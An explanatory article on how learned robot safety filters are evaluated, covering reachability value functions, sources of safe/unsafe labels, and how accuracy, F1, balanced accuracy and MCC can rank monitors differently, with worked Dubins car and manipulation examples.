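# Measuring learned safety filters: safety rates, balanced accuracy and failure counts

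## What a learned safety filter does and which parts can be tested

A safety filter is software that checks each action a robot's controller chooses before the robot carries it out, and replaces the action if it would lead to a failure such as a collision or a spill. The controller may be a hand-written program, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Engineers call it the task policy, where a policy is any rule that turns the robot's situation into an action. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed many such methods and found the same modules in nearly all of them. A monitor predicts whether danger lies ahead, a fallback policy supplies safe actions, and a rule decides when the fallback policy takes over.

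In a learned safety filter, neural networks serve as the monitor and usually the fallback policy. Networks make errors, so researchers have to measure how often a filter lets a failure through and how much harmless activity it blocks. They have several scores for this, which apply to different parts of the filter.

### Failures and states that lead to them

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant. Designers begin by defining the failure set, which contains every state that counts as a failure. For the racing simulator in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), these are the states in which the car is off the track or touching another car.

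A robot can be unsafe before it enters the failure set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac give the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, use a vehicle that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop, so when it is 8 metres from a wall it can no longer avoid a crash, even though it is still undamaged. The unsafe set contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. This includes the failure set and usually many other states.

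An estimate of the unsafe set can flag danger before a failure detector does. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a simulated arm lift a green block from between two red ones, and counted it as a failure if a red block fell over. In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, their estimate of the unsafe set flagged the sequence at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Their failure detector responded only at the last step, when the blocks were already down.

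A filter based on the exact unsafe set could let the task policy act without interruption until an action was about to carry the robot into that set. Hsu and colleagues call this the perfect, or least restrictive, filter. A filter that treats too many states as unsafe may still prevent every failure, but it interrupts the task policy more often. At the extreme, a filter that never lets the robot move prevents collisions with fixed obstacles but also stops the robot from doing any work.

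### The safety value function and the switching rule

Most of the filters considered here rest on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that computes the unsafe set from a single function. The designer supplies a margin function l(s), which is negative when the state s is a failure and positive otherwise. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. Each policy the robot could follow from s has a smallest margin over the indefinite future, and the safety value function V(s) is the largest of these smallest margins. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) writes the margin as h and V(s) as the supremum over policies of the infimum of h over time. If V(s) is negative, every policy leads to failure, and s belongs to the unsafe set.

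Nobody can check every policy over an endless future, but the value function also satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead, the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Suppose the margin is now 2 and the robot has two actions, one leading to a state of value 0.5 and the other to a state of value −0.2. The better action gives 0.5, which is smaller than the margin, so the current state has value 0.5 and is safe. If both actions led to states of negative value, the current state would be unsafe despite its margin of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards over time. This equation instead uses the lowest margin over time, so good driving after a collision can't make up for it.

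The same function yields both working parts of the filter. Its sign serves as the monitor, and the fallback policy picks whichever action leads to the highest value. (Some authors reverse the signs, so that a positive value means danger.) The switching rule used by Nakamura and colleagues predicts the state s′ that the proposed action would produce and compares its value with a threshold ε:

- if V(s′) > ε, the robot executes the task policy's action;
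- otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action.

With an exact value function, the threshold could be zero, but practitioners set it higher to allow for numerical error and delay. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the simulated block task and 0.3 on a real arm. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used 0.1 in a different block task. Each threshold is in the units of its own filter's value function, so 0.4 in one paper need not be more cautious than 0.1 in another. Within one filter, a higher threshold means more overrides and fewer dangerous actions let through, so any score for the filter in operation applies only to the threshold used.

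Switching outright can be jerky. Oh and colleagues instead search for the action closest to the driver's own that still meets a safety condition. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) develops a similar smooth correction for robots that work from images. Interventions by these filters vary in size, which a count alone doesn't capture.

### Why the value function is learned

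A computer can solve the Bellman equation on a grid of states for a small system, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables give a million states and ten give 10^20. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore proposed approximating the value function with reinforcement learning.

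To do so they had to change the equation. In its original form it has spurious solutions: a constant lower than every margin satisfies it everywhere. The modified version includes a discount factor γ, a number slightly below one:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

Repeated updates with this equation converge to a single solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that this solution approaches the original value function as γ approaches one. For any γ below one, the present margin carries some weight, so a state whose failure lies many steps ahead can get a value just above zero. Seo and colleagues used 0.9999 in their simplest test, which keeps this distortion small. The network's approximation error adds to it.

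A robot using cameras to lift an open bag of sweets cannot directly measure each sweet's position, and nobody has a usable formula for how the sweets slide. Nakamura and colleagues instead used a world model, a learned model with two parts. An encoder compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and a transition model predicts how an action changes it. A classifier trained on images labelled as failures or non-failures replaces the margin function. The reinforcement learning then runs on sequences simulated in the world model, so it causes no further real spills. For the bag task, the team recorded 1,300 sequences on the real arm, including 150 demonstrations that ended with sweets on the table. Filters built this way are called latent safety filters.

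A latent safety filter inherits the errors of its world model, which can make it treat safe states as unsafe or unsafe states as safe. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter wrongly treated states as unsafe if escape required a right turn. Seo and colleagues' world model had no data on cars entering a forbidden region, and it predicted that a car driving in would jump to a safe place. The encoder can also lose information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if a safe and an unsafe situation share one latent state, any filter that reads only the latent state and the proposed action must be wrong about one of them.

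### The Dubins car

The standard test case is the Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that only moves forward and has a limited turning circle. Its state has three variables, the position coordinates p_x and p_y and the heading θ. Nakamura and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use a version that travels at a constant 1 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds, the car's steering is set to go straight or to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. A round obstacle of radius 0.5 m sits at the origin, so the failure set is every state with p_x² + p_y² < 0.25, at any heading.

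The geometry is simple enough to work out part of the unsafe set by hand. At full steering, the car follows a circle of radius 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. If it is heading straight for the middle of the obstacle, it must start turning at least 1.02 m from the centre to miss it. Between 1.02 m and 0.5 m from the centre, the car has not yet hit the obstacle but can no longer avoid it. At 1 m/s, it crosses that stretch in about half a second, or ten decisions. A car at the same spot but driving away from the obstacle is safe, so the state has to include the heading.

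This problem has only three variables, so researchers can solve it exactly on a grid without a learned filter. The solution gives them the true label of every grid state, which they can use to check a learned monitor. Nakamura and colleagues gave their latent filter only an image of 128 by 128 pixels and the heading. For comparison, they trained a second filter with the same learning method but gave it the true state.

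### Monitor, fallback policy and whole loop

Researchers can test the monitor without moving a robot by giving it states whose true labels they know and counting its mistakes. The error rates, accuracy, F1 score and balanced accuracy all summarise that count.

Testing the fallback policy requires a simulation or a real run. The tester places the robot in states from which rescue is still possible, hands control to the fallback policy from the first step, and records the safety rate, which is the share of runs that end without a failure. On the Dubins car, Nakamura and colleagues' latent fallback policy kept 240 of 250 runs safe, and the one with access to the true state kept 246 safe. There was no task policy to overrule, so the monitor did not affect either figure.

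A test of the whole loop runs the task policy with the filter active and measures failures, completed tasks, incompletions (runs that neither fail nor finish) and the share of actions that the filter overrides. In the simulated block task, over 50 starting positions, red blocks fell in 36% of runs without a filter and in 20% with the latent filter. Such a result depends on the task policy as well as the filter. When Nakamura and colleagues added their filter to a well-trained policy for the bag task, the policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it. Those runs are fair evidence that the filter does not interfere with a good policy, but they can hardly show that it prevents spills, because there were almost none to prevent.

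The monitor also has to match the fallback policy. According to a theorem in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), any fallback policy works if the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy can keep the system safe. Mootz and colleagues label actions this way, counting one as a hazard if their own fallback policy cannot recover from it, even if a better one could. A guarantee for one component does not extend to the rest. Seo and colleagues obtain a statistical guarantee for the component that detects unfamiliar situations, but say they have none for the filter as a whole.

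### Four outcomes and two error rates

A monitor that labels states safe or unsafe has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. The table shows each outcome as a share of all states tested, for the latent monitor of Nakamura and colleagues on the Dubins car.

| True condition | Monitor's label | Outcome | Share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Correct | 75.9% |
| Safe | Unsafe | False alarm | 2.1% |
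| Unsafe | Safe | Missed danger | 0.3% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Correct | 21.7% |

The 0.3% is a share of all the states tested, most of which were safe, so it understates how often the monitor misses a dangerous state. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe states that the monitor classifies as safe, which is 0.3 out of 22.0, or about 1.4%. With so few misses, rounding in the published figures means the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 1.6%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that the monitor classifies as unsafe, which is 2.1 out of 78.0, or 2.7%. For the monitor with access to the true state, the published shares give a false-safe rate of 5.0% and a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The camera-based monitor therefore missed fewer unsafe states but raised more false alarms.

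Many papers report these errors as false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of "positive" varies. In medicine a positive test usually means that something is wrong, so a false positive is a false alarm. The latent-filter papers of Nakamura and colleagues and Seo and colleagues treat "safe" as the positive class when they score a monitor, so a false positive is a missed danger. Seo and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0.30 for an earlier filter and 0.05 for their own, meaning that the first classified 30% of unsafe states as safe and the second 5%. But when they discuss detecting unfamiliar situations in the same paper, a false positive is a familiar situation wrongly flagged, which is a false alarm. Mootz and colleagues label the hazard 1 and avoid the word "positive". Their "miss" is a false-safe rate and their "refusals" a false-alarm rate, both counted over proposed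 actions rather than states.

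## Where the labels "safe" and "unsafe" come from

To calculate a monitor's error rate, researchers need true labels to compare with the monitor's. For the Dubins car, they get these from a grid solution. Nobody has such a solution for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, so researchers label the failures that a person or a simulator can detect. In other simulated tasks, they test whether a particular backup controller can still prevent a failure. The three methods label many states differently, so the same monitor can score well under one and badly under another.

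### Solving a small system on a grid

A grid solver divides each state variable into evenly spaced values and stores one number for every combination. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a solver that fills the grid with values of the margin function, works backward in time until the numbers stop changing, and interpolates for states between grid points.

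The result is exact for the solver's equations of motion, apart from small errors due to the grid spacing. A simulated Dubins car follows those same equations, so only states close to the boundary of the unsafe set are in doubt. For a real car whose tyres slip, the labels would describe only a model of the car. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) puts "ground-truth" in quotation marks when describing its grid solution, even though its car is simulated.

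The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so memory soon runs out. Based on the figures in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a six-variable grid with 101 values per variable takes several terabytes to store. Grid solvers rarely go beyond five or six variables. A robot arm needs at least two per joint, one for position and one for velocity, so the seven-joint arm that Nakamura and colleagues used has at least 14, not counting those for the objects on the table. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes direct use of the method as intractable in most cases, and uses the Dubins car as its practice example.

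Compressing images into a latent state doesn't solve this problem. Nakamura and colleagues' world model used 544 numbers to describe the three-variable Dubins car, so they computed the solution on a grid over the car's true state and compared the latent monitor with it. Exact labels are thus available mainly for systems simple enough not to need a learned filter. A good score on the Dubins car shows that the learning method can work, but it is weak evidence that the method will work on harder tasks, such as those involving bags of sweets.

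### Labelling visible failures

A simulator can label failures automatically because it has the position of every object. In the block task, Nakamura and colleagues counted a red block as fallen when it leaned to within 1 radian of the ground plane, or more than about 33 degrees from upright. None of the filters they compared had access to this angle.

For the real arm, the lead author labelled 1,300 recordings by hand in about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds each. The work went quickly because each recording needed only one mark, at the frame where the spill began. Every earlier frame counted as safe and every later one as a failure. This shortcut relies on the failure being permanent, as it is when sweets spill. A recording of a car that leaves the track and drives back onto it would need more than one mark.

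Such labels are easy to produce, but they identify only the failure set, not the larger unsafe set. In the recorded block sequence, the red blocks began to tip at step 14 and had fallen at step 28. Steps 0 to 28 make 29 frames. The table compares two monitors, one that raises the alarm from step 14 onwards and one that raises it only at step 28. It shows their errors under each kind of label, assuming the fall was unavoidable from step 14.

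| Monitor | Errors against visible failures | Errors against the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from step 14 | 14 false alarms in 28 safe frames | None |
| Alarm only at step 28 | None | 14 missed dangers in 15 unsafe frames |

At step 14 nothing has fallen, but the robot can no longer prevent the fall. A monitor that raises no alarm at this step is right if it is graded on visible failures and wrong if it is graded on the unsafe set. A filter has to intervene while the fall can still be prevented, so this monitor would be useless in a filter even though it gets a perfect score on visible failures.

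However, nobody has computed the exact unsafe set for the blocks. Nakamura and colleagues judged the alarm at step 14 correct because the blocks were tipping and later fell. A recorded failure is weaker evidence that a state was unsafe than it appears, because it only shows what happened under the actions the robot took. The gripper might have been able to steady a block. A tester could restore the simulator to step 14 and try other actions. One successful rescue would prove the state safe, but failed attempts could not prove it unsafe, because an untried action might still work.

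### Testing whether a backup controller can recover

Mootz and colleagues avoid the search over all possible rescues by fixing one backup policy π_b in advance. From a state x, they let this policy act for H steps, which gives the states x_0 = x, x_1 and so on up to x_H. The recoverable set is

C = { x : x_0, …, x_H ∉ F and x_H ∈ T }

F is the failure set, and T is a set of failure-free states that the robot never leaves under the backup policy. A state is recoverable if the backup policy takes the robot from that state to T without entering F. A proposed action is a hazard if it takes the robot to a state outside C.

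Their robot is a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in it. Each action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes for ten actions. If the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking, the action counts as a hazard. In 2,500 test runs, the ball was always at rest after the ten braking actions and touched nothing afterwards, which supports the choice of ten. Of the 180,000 actions in their data, 16.8% were hazards. The computation this method needs grows with the number of actions to label, rather than exponentially with the number of state variables. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, since on hardware each hazard would be a real collision.

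Every recoverable state is safe in the strict sense, because the backup policy avoids failure from it. But some safe states are not recoverable. Suppose the Dubins car's backup policy always steers hard left. The car is 1 m short of the obstacle's centre, measured along its heading, and driving straight would take it 0.3 m to the right of that centre. If it turns left, it follows a circle of radius 0.8 m whose centre is 1.12 m from the obstacle's centre. The car crashes because the two centres must be at least 1.3 m apart, the sum of the two radii, for it to clear the obstacle. If it turns right, the centre of its circle is 1.49 m away, and the car gets past. The state is therefore safe, but this method labels it unsafe because the left-turning backup policy cannot recover from it.

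"Unsafe" here means unsafe for that backup policy. The failure set lies inside the true unsafe set, which lies inside the set of unrecoverable states. The strictest label is the most relevant for a filter that will use the same backup policy, since a filter that can only turn left can't be rescued by a right turn. Mootz and colleagues prove that from any recoverable state, the backup policy's action leads to another recoverable state, so a filter that starts in one can always refuse an action safely. These labels cause problems when researchers compare filters with different backup policies, because different states are unsafe for each filter. A monitor that correctly predicted the right-turn rescue would be counted as missing a danger under the left-turning labels.

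The definition can also change during a project. Mootz and colleagues trained all their models on earlier labels that ignored contacts during the five pushes, then graded them on the final labels, which include those contacts. This change may have caused some of the errors. It affects all the designs they compared, so the ranking of the designs is probably more trustworthy than the absolute error rates.

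### What a shifted threshold does to the scores

Many failures have no natural boundary, so researchers choose one. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and counted the wax as overheated when its average brightness in an infrared image exceeded 0.75. The camera covered 57 to 77°C, so 0.75 corresponds to 72°C and each 0.05 of brightness to one degree. Their filter with infrared input intervened at an average brightness of 0.695. If they had set the limit at 70°C, a brightness of 0.65, the average intervention would have come after the failure.

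In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, and a run counted as a spill only if it dropped more than five grains of rice, so a run that dropped four was safe. Nakamura and colleagues counted a single dropped sweet as a violation, so the two papers' spill rates measure different things.

Tightening the definition of failure changes some states from safe to unsafe and none the other way. If the monitor stays the same, missed dangers therefore cannot decrease and false alarms cannot increase. The error rates can rise or fall, because the numbers of safe and unsafe states also change. The safety rate of a fixed set of runs cannot rise.

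The effect can be large when errors cluster near the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues' latent monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% of all Dubins car states. If a slightly larger obstacle made exactly those states unsafe, the false-alarm rate would drop from 2.7% to zero without any change to the monitor. The false-safe rate would also fall, from 1.4% to 1.2%, because there would be more unsafe states but the same number of misses.

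Shifting the failure threshold moves the whole unsafe set. Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting a constant δ from the margin function lowers the safety value function by exactly δ everywhere, because subtracting δ from each of several numbers lowers their minimum and maximum by δ. If the designer subtracts 0.6 from every margin, a state with margin 2 and value 0.5 becomes unsafe because its value falls to −0.1, even though its margin of 1.4 is still far from failure. For a Dubins car heading straight at the obstacle, shrinking the obstacle's radius from 0.5 m to 0.3 m lets the car wait until it is about 0.75 m from the centre before turning away, instead of 1.02 m.

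Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a filter that accepts an image of the situation to avoid. They kept its value network fixed, defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of the place in the image, and recalibrated the filter's threshold for each radius. The table gives the false-safe rate and two summary scores. F1 combines the share of safe states that the monitor labels "safe" with the share of its "safe" labels that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the monitor's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

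| Failure radius | False-safe rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 14.5% | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 m | 11.1% | 0.977 | 0.932 |
| 0.5 m | 8.2% | 0.971 | 0.942 |

The filter scores best on F1 at the smallest radius and best on balanced accuracy at the largest. This is probably because a smaller failure region means fewer unsafe states, so errors in a thin strip along the boundary make up a larger share of them. Accuracy on unsafe states counts for half of balanced accuracy, while F1 mostly reflects the safe states, which are far more numerous. The filter's threshold also changed with the radius, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

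### Grading a filter with its own failure classifier

The learned classifier that replaces the margin function in a latent safety filter could also supply the labels for testing the filter, which would save a lot of work. But the filter was trained to avoid whatever this classifier marks as a failure, so any failure the classifier misses would be missing from both the training and the test. The test could show whether reinforcement learning solved the problem it was given, but not whether the classifier identifies failures correctly.

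In an extreme case, Seo and colleagues trained a Dubins car classifier on 1,000 expert runs, none of which entered the unsafe set. It still reached an accuracy of 0.82, close to what a classifier would get by labeling everything safe, since the obstacle covers only about a fifth of a square 2 m across. The ordinary latent filter built on it had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 against the grid solution, no better than labeling every state safe. If the classifier did label everything safe, counting the filter's failures by the classifier's labels would have found none.

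A classifier that is highly accurate on recorded data can still give wrong labels in use, because the fallback policy can steer the robot into the states that the classifier gets wrong. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated vehicle that heats up on a hot disc and fails when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the disc. Their camera-only model missed about one in twenty overheated states in the test data, yet the fallback policy trained with it stopped the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. The camera-based classifier would tend to label this safe, while the simulator's heat variable shows a failure. With an infrared camera as a second input, the policy drove the vehicle off the disc in time.

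It is reasonable to grade a filter with a learned classifier only after checking the classifier against independent labels, on states that the filtered robot actually reaches. Even a careful hardware test can depend on the classifier. In the wax trials, Kim and colleagues stopped each run after a safe lift or when the learned classifier's output fell below zero. If the classifier flagged overheating too early, the run would end as a failed lift while the wax was still below 72°C. The researchers also recorded the infrared brightness at each intervention, a measurement that does not depend on the classifier's output.

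## Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy

If every test state has a true label, a researcher can sort a monitor's answers into four groups: S safe states labelled safe, A safe states labelled unsafe (false alarms), M unsafe states labelled safe (missed dangers), and U unsafe states labelled unsafe. Most papers combine the four counts into one score so that readers can rank monitors. The choice of score can change which of two monitors ranks first, even when the counts stay the same.

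### The formulas

Accuracy is the share of all states that the monitor labels correctly:

Accuracy = (S + U) / (S + A + M + U)

Precision and recall concentrate on one class, the "positive" one. In the latent-filter papers that class is "safe". Precision is then the share of the monitor's "safe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of safe states that the monitor labels safe:

Precision = S / (S + M)

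Recall = S / (S + A)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. It simplifies to

F1 = 2S / (2S + A + M)

U is missing from this formula, so F1 gives no direct credit for recognising danger. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [ S / (S + A) + U / (U + M) ]

The first fraction is one minus the false-alarm rate and the second is one minus the false-safe rate, which gives a more convenient form:

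Balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-safe rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

If a tester doubles the number of unsafe states by adding more of the same kind, U and M both double, so the false-safe rate and balanced accuracy stay the same, but accuracy changes. If q is the share of unsafe states in the test, accuracy equals 1 − q × (false-safe rate) − (1 − q) × (false-alarm rate), so errors on a rare class have little effect on it. Accuracy equals balanced accuracy when q is one half. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, checked 22 scores by cutting the share of positive cases from 10% to 1% while holding the error rate within each class fixed. Balanced accuracy was among the 11 that stayed the same, while accuracy, precision and F1 changed.

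"False-safe rate" can mean two things. *VertexCBF* (2026), which trains neural networks to certify safe regions, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* define it as, among states predicted safe, the share from which the system fails. This is one minus precision. The term can also mean the share of truly unsafe states that are predicted safe. By this second definition, the Dubins car monitors of Nakamura and colleagues have false-safe rates of 1.4% (from images) and 5.0% (from the true state). By the first, the rates calculated from the same published shares are 0.4% and 1.4%. A rate of 1.4% could therefore describe either monitor, depending on the definition.

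The prediction-based version of the rate is undefined for a monitor that labels no states safe, because its denominator is zero. *VertexCBF* leaves such training runs out of its average and also reports an "effective safe volume", the share of the state space that the monitor labels safe and simulation confirms as safe. This volume is zero when the monitor labels nothing safe.

### A monitor that always answers "safe"

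About 78% of the Dubins car's test states are safe. A monitor that ignores its input and labels every state safe would never cause a filter to intervene. Out of 100 states, S is 78, M is 22, and A and U are zero. The monitor's accuracy and precision are both 0.78 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 156/178, or about 0.88. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, because its false-safe rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is zero.

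A monitor that always answers "safe" scores higher on accuracy and F1 as unsafe states become rarer. With 1% of states unsafe, its accuracy is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.995, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.50. The high F1 also depends on treating "safe" as the positive class. If "unsafe" is the positive class, F1 becomes 2U / (2U + A + M), and the same monitor scores zero. Balanced accuracy is the same whichever class is positive. It is also 0.50, on average, for any monitor that guesses, because one that answers "safe" at random with probability p has a false-safe rate of p and a false-alarm rate of 1 − p.

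*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) credits Brodersen and colleagues with setting out the advantages of balanced accuracy over plain accuracy in 2010. The measure itself is older. Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950 introduced the index 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is the same measure rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The warning about accuracy and F1 is also well established in statistics. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) describes the results that both scores give on unbalanced data as dangerously overoptimistic.

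Real filters can also score 0.50, as happened when Seo and colleagues trained an ordinary latent filter on 1,000 expert runs alone. They then added between 10 and 1,000 runs with random steering, some of which entered the unsafe set. With this data they retrained both the ordinary filter and their own, which also treats unfamiliar predictions of the world model as failures. The percentages in the table are shares of the training data.

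| Random runs added | Unsafe states | Failure states | Accuracy of failure classifier | Balanced accuracy, ordinary filter | Balanced accuracy, uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
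| 1,000 | 15.0% | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Adding ten random runs, about 1% of the total, raises the ordinary filter's score from 0.50 to 0.79. With 500 or more runs the two filters score the same, so modelling uncertainty helps only on the sparser datasets. The ordinary filter and the classifier both dip at 100 runs, but the table gives one figure per cell and no measure of spread, so the dip could be chance.

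Across the six datasets, the classifier's accuracy varies by 15 percentage points and the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy varies by 47. Part of that difference comes from the labels, because the classifier only has to recognise failures, while the filter has to recognise the whole unsafe set.

### Two monitors that change places

The always-safe monitor is an extreme case, but the choice of score can also reverse the order of two good monitors, as it does for the pair that Nakamura and colleagues tested on the Dubins car. They call the monitor with access to the true state "privileged". They published F1 and the four shares, and the other scores below are calculated from those shares.

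| Score | Privileged monitor | Image-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (calculated) | 0.981 | 0.976 |
| Precision (calculated) | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Recall (calculated) | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| F1 (published) | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Balanced accuracy (calculated) | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The privileged monitor has higher accuracy and F1, but the image-based monitor has higher balanced accuracy. Per 1,000 states, the privileged monitor makes 19 errors, including 11 missed dangers, while the image-based monitor makes 24, including 3 missed dangers. Accuracy depends only on the total number of errors. F1 also adds missed dangers and false alarms together, so it ranks monitors with this few errors almost by their total. Balanced accuracy gives a missed danger more weight than a false alarm because it divides missed dangers by the 220 unsafe states and false alarms by the 780 safe ones. Rounding in the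 published shares is too small to change the order on balanced accuracy.

The monitors' ranking on accuracy and F1 also depends on the share of unsafe states in the test. If that share were a third instead of 22% and both monitors kept their error rates, the image-based monitor would rank first on accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the image-based monitor closely matches the privileged one, and every score in the table supports that. But the two monitors differ most in their false-safe rates, 5.0% against 1.4%, and the F1 scores don't show this difference.

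### The case for the Matthews correlation

Some statisticians prefer another summary, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

MCC = (S × U − M × A) / √[ (S + M)(A + U)(S + A)(M + U) ]

It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect monitor. For the two Dubins car monitors it comes to 0.944 (privileged) and 0.933 (image-based), again by calculation, so it agrees with F1 on the order. Chicco and colleagues derive a formula that explains why:

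MCC = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × √[ φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β)) ]

Here φ is the share of states that are safe and β is the share that the monitor labels safe. For the image-based monitor, φ is 0.780 and β is 0.762, so it labels more states unsafe than actually are. The square root is 0.973, and multiplying 0.959 by it gives 0.933. The privileged monitor labels almost exactly the right share of states safe, so its square root is close to one.

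They argue for MCC because it is high only when the monitor is accurate on both classes and both of its labels are reliable. Balanced accuracy can be high even when one of the labels is unreliable. In one of their examples, a classifier finds 100 of 101 positive cases and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 negative ones. If the positive cases were unsafe states, this monitor would have a balanced accuracy of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.136. 98% of its alarms would be false, which means about 50 needless interventions for every justified one.

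Chicco and colleagues also point out a drawback of this sensitivity. A classifier that is right on 80% of each class in a dataset with 5% positives gets an MCC of 0.3, while one that is right on only 70% of each class in a balanced dataset gets 0.4. They therefore recommend the rescaled form of balanced accuracy for comparisons across datasets.

Safety-filter papers are in this position, since each uses its own system and failure set. A grid test also weights every region of the state space equally, whether or not a robot ever goes there. MCC on such a grid reflects how reliable alarms are at a mix of safe and unsafe states that no robot encounters. It would be more informative on recorded runs, where these states occur about as often as they do in use.

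The strongest recent argument for balanced accuracy comes from another field, language model evaluation, and applies only partly to learned safety filters. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider automated judges, programs that grade language models' answers so that researchers can compare how often two models break a rule. If the true frequencies differ by Δ, a judge measures a difference of (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × Δ, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the true difference.

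In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 answers are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and a higher F1, but judge A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

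A judge's false positives and false negatives are harmful because they distort a measured difference, and both distort it equally. A safety filter that misses a danger lets a robot crash, while a false alarm interrupts the robot's work. The derivation by Collot and colleagues therefore does not justify weighing a filter's two kinds of error equally.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

Seo and colleagues have a second Dubins car test that shows how much an equal weighting can conceal. The failure set is the region more than 0.6 m above or below the centre line (|p_y| > 0.6), and none of the 1,000 training runs enters it. A filter can only learn to avoid the region by noticing that the world model's predictions there are unreliable. The researchers compared several ways of detecting this and built a filter on each:

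- Their own method trains ten networks to predict the next latent state and measures how far the predictions disagree, beyond the noise that each network itself expects.
- "Total uncertainty" uses the variance of the networks' average predictions and does not separate out that noise.
- The "transition ensemble" trains several versions of the world model's transition model and compares their predictions.
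- "Maximum noise" uses the largest variance that any of the networks predicts.
- The two density methods estimate how common a latent state is in the training data, either together with the action or alone.

They then scored each monitor against a grid solution and ran each fallback policy from random starting states to measure its safety rate. The false-alarm rates below are calculated here as one minus the published recall.

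| Detection method | False-safe rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network disagreement | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.967 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.926 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Transition ensemble | 0.024 | 0.154 | 0.904 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Maximum noise | 0.119 | 0.215 | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.790 |
| Density of state and action | 0.123 | 0.019 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.769 |
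| Density of state alone | 0.438 | 0.007 | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.640 |

For the last method, the paper prints a precision of 0.799, a recall of 0.993 and an F1 of 0.667. These cannot all be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. If precision and F1 are swapped, a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 0.993 give an F1 of 0.798, which matches the printed 0.799 apart from rounding. The table above uses the swapped value.

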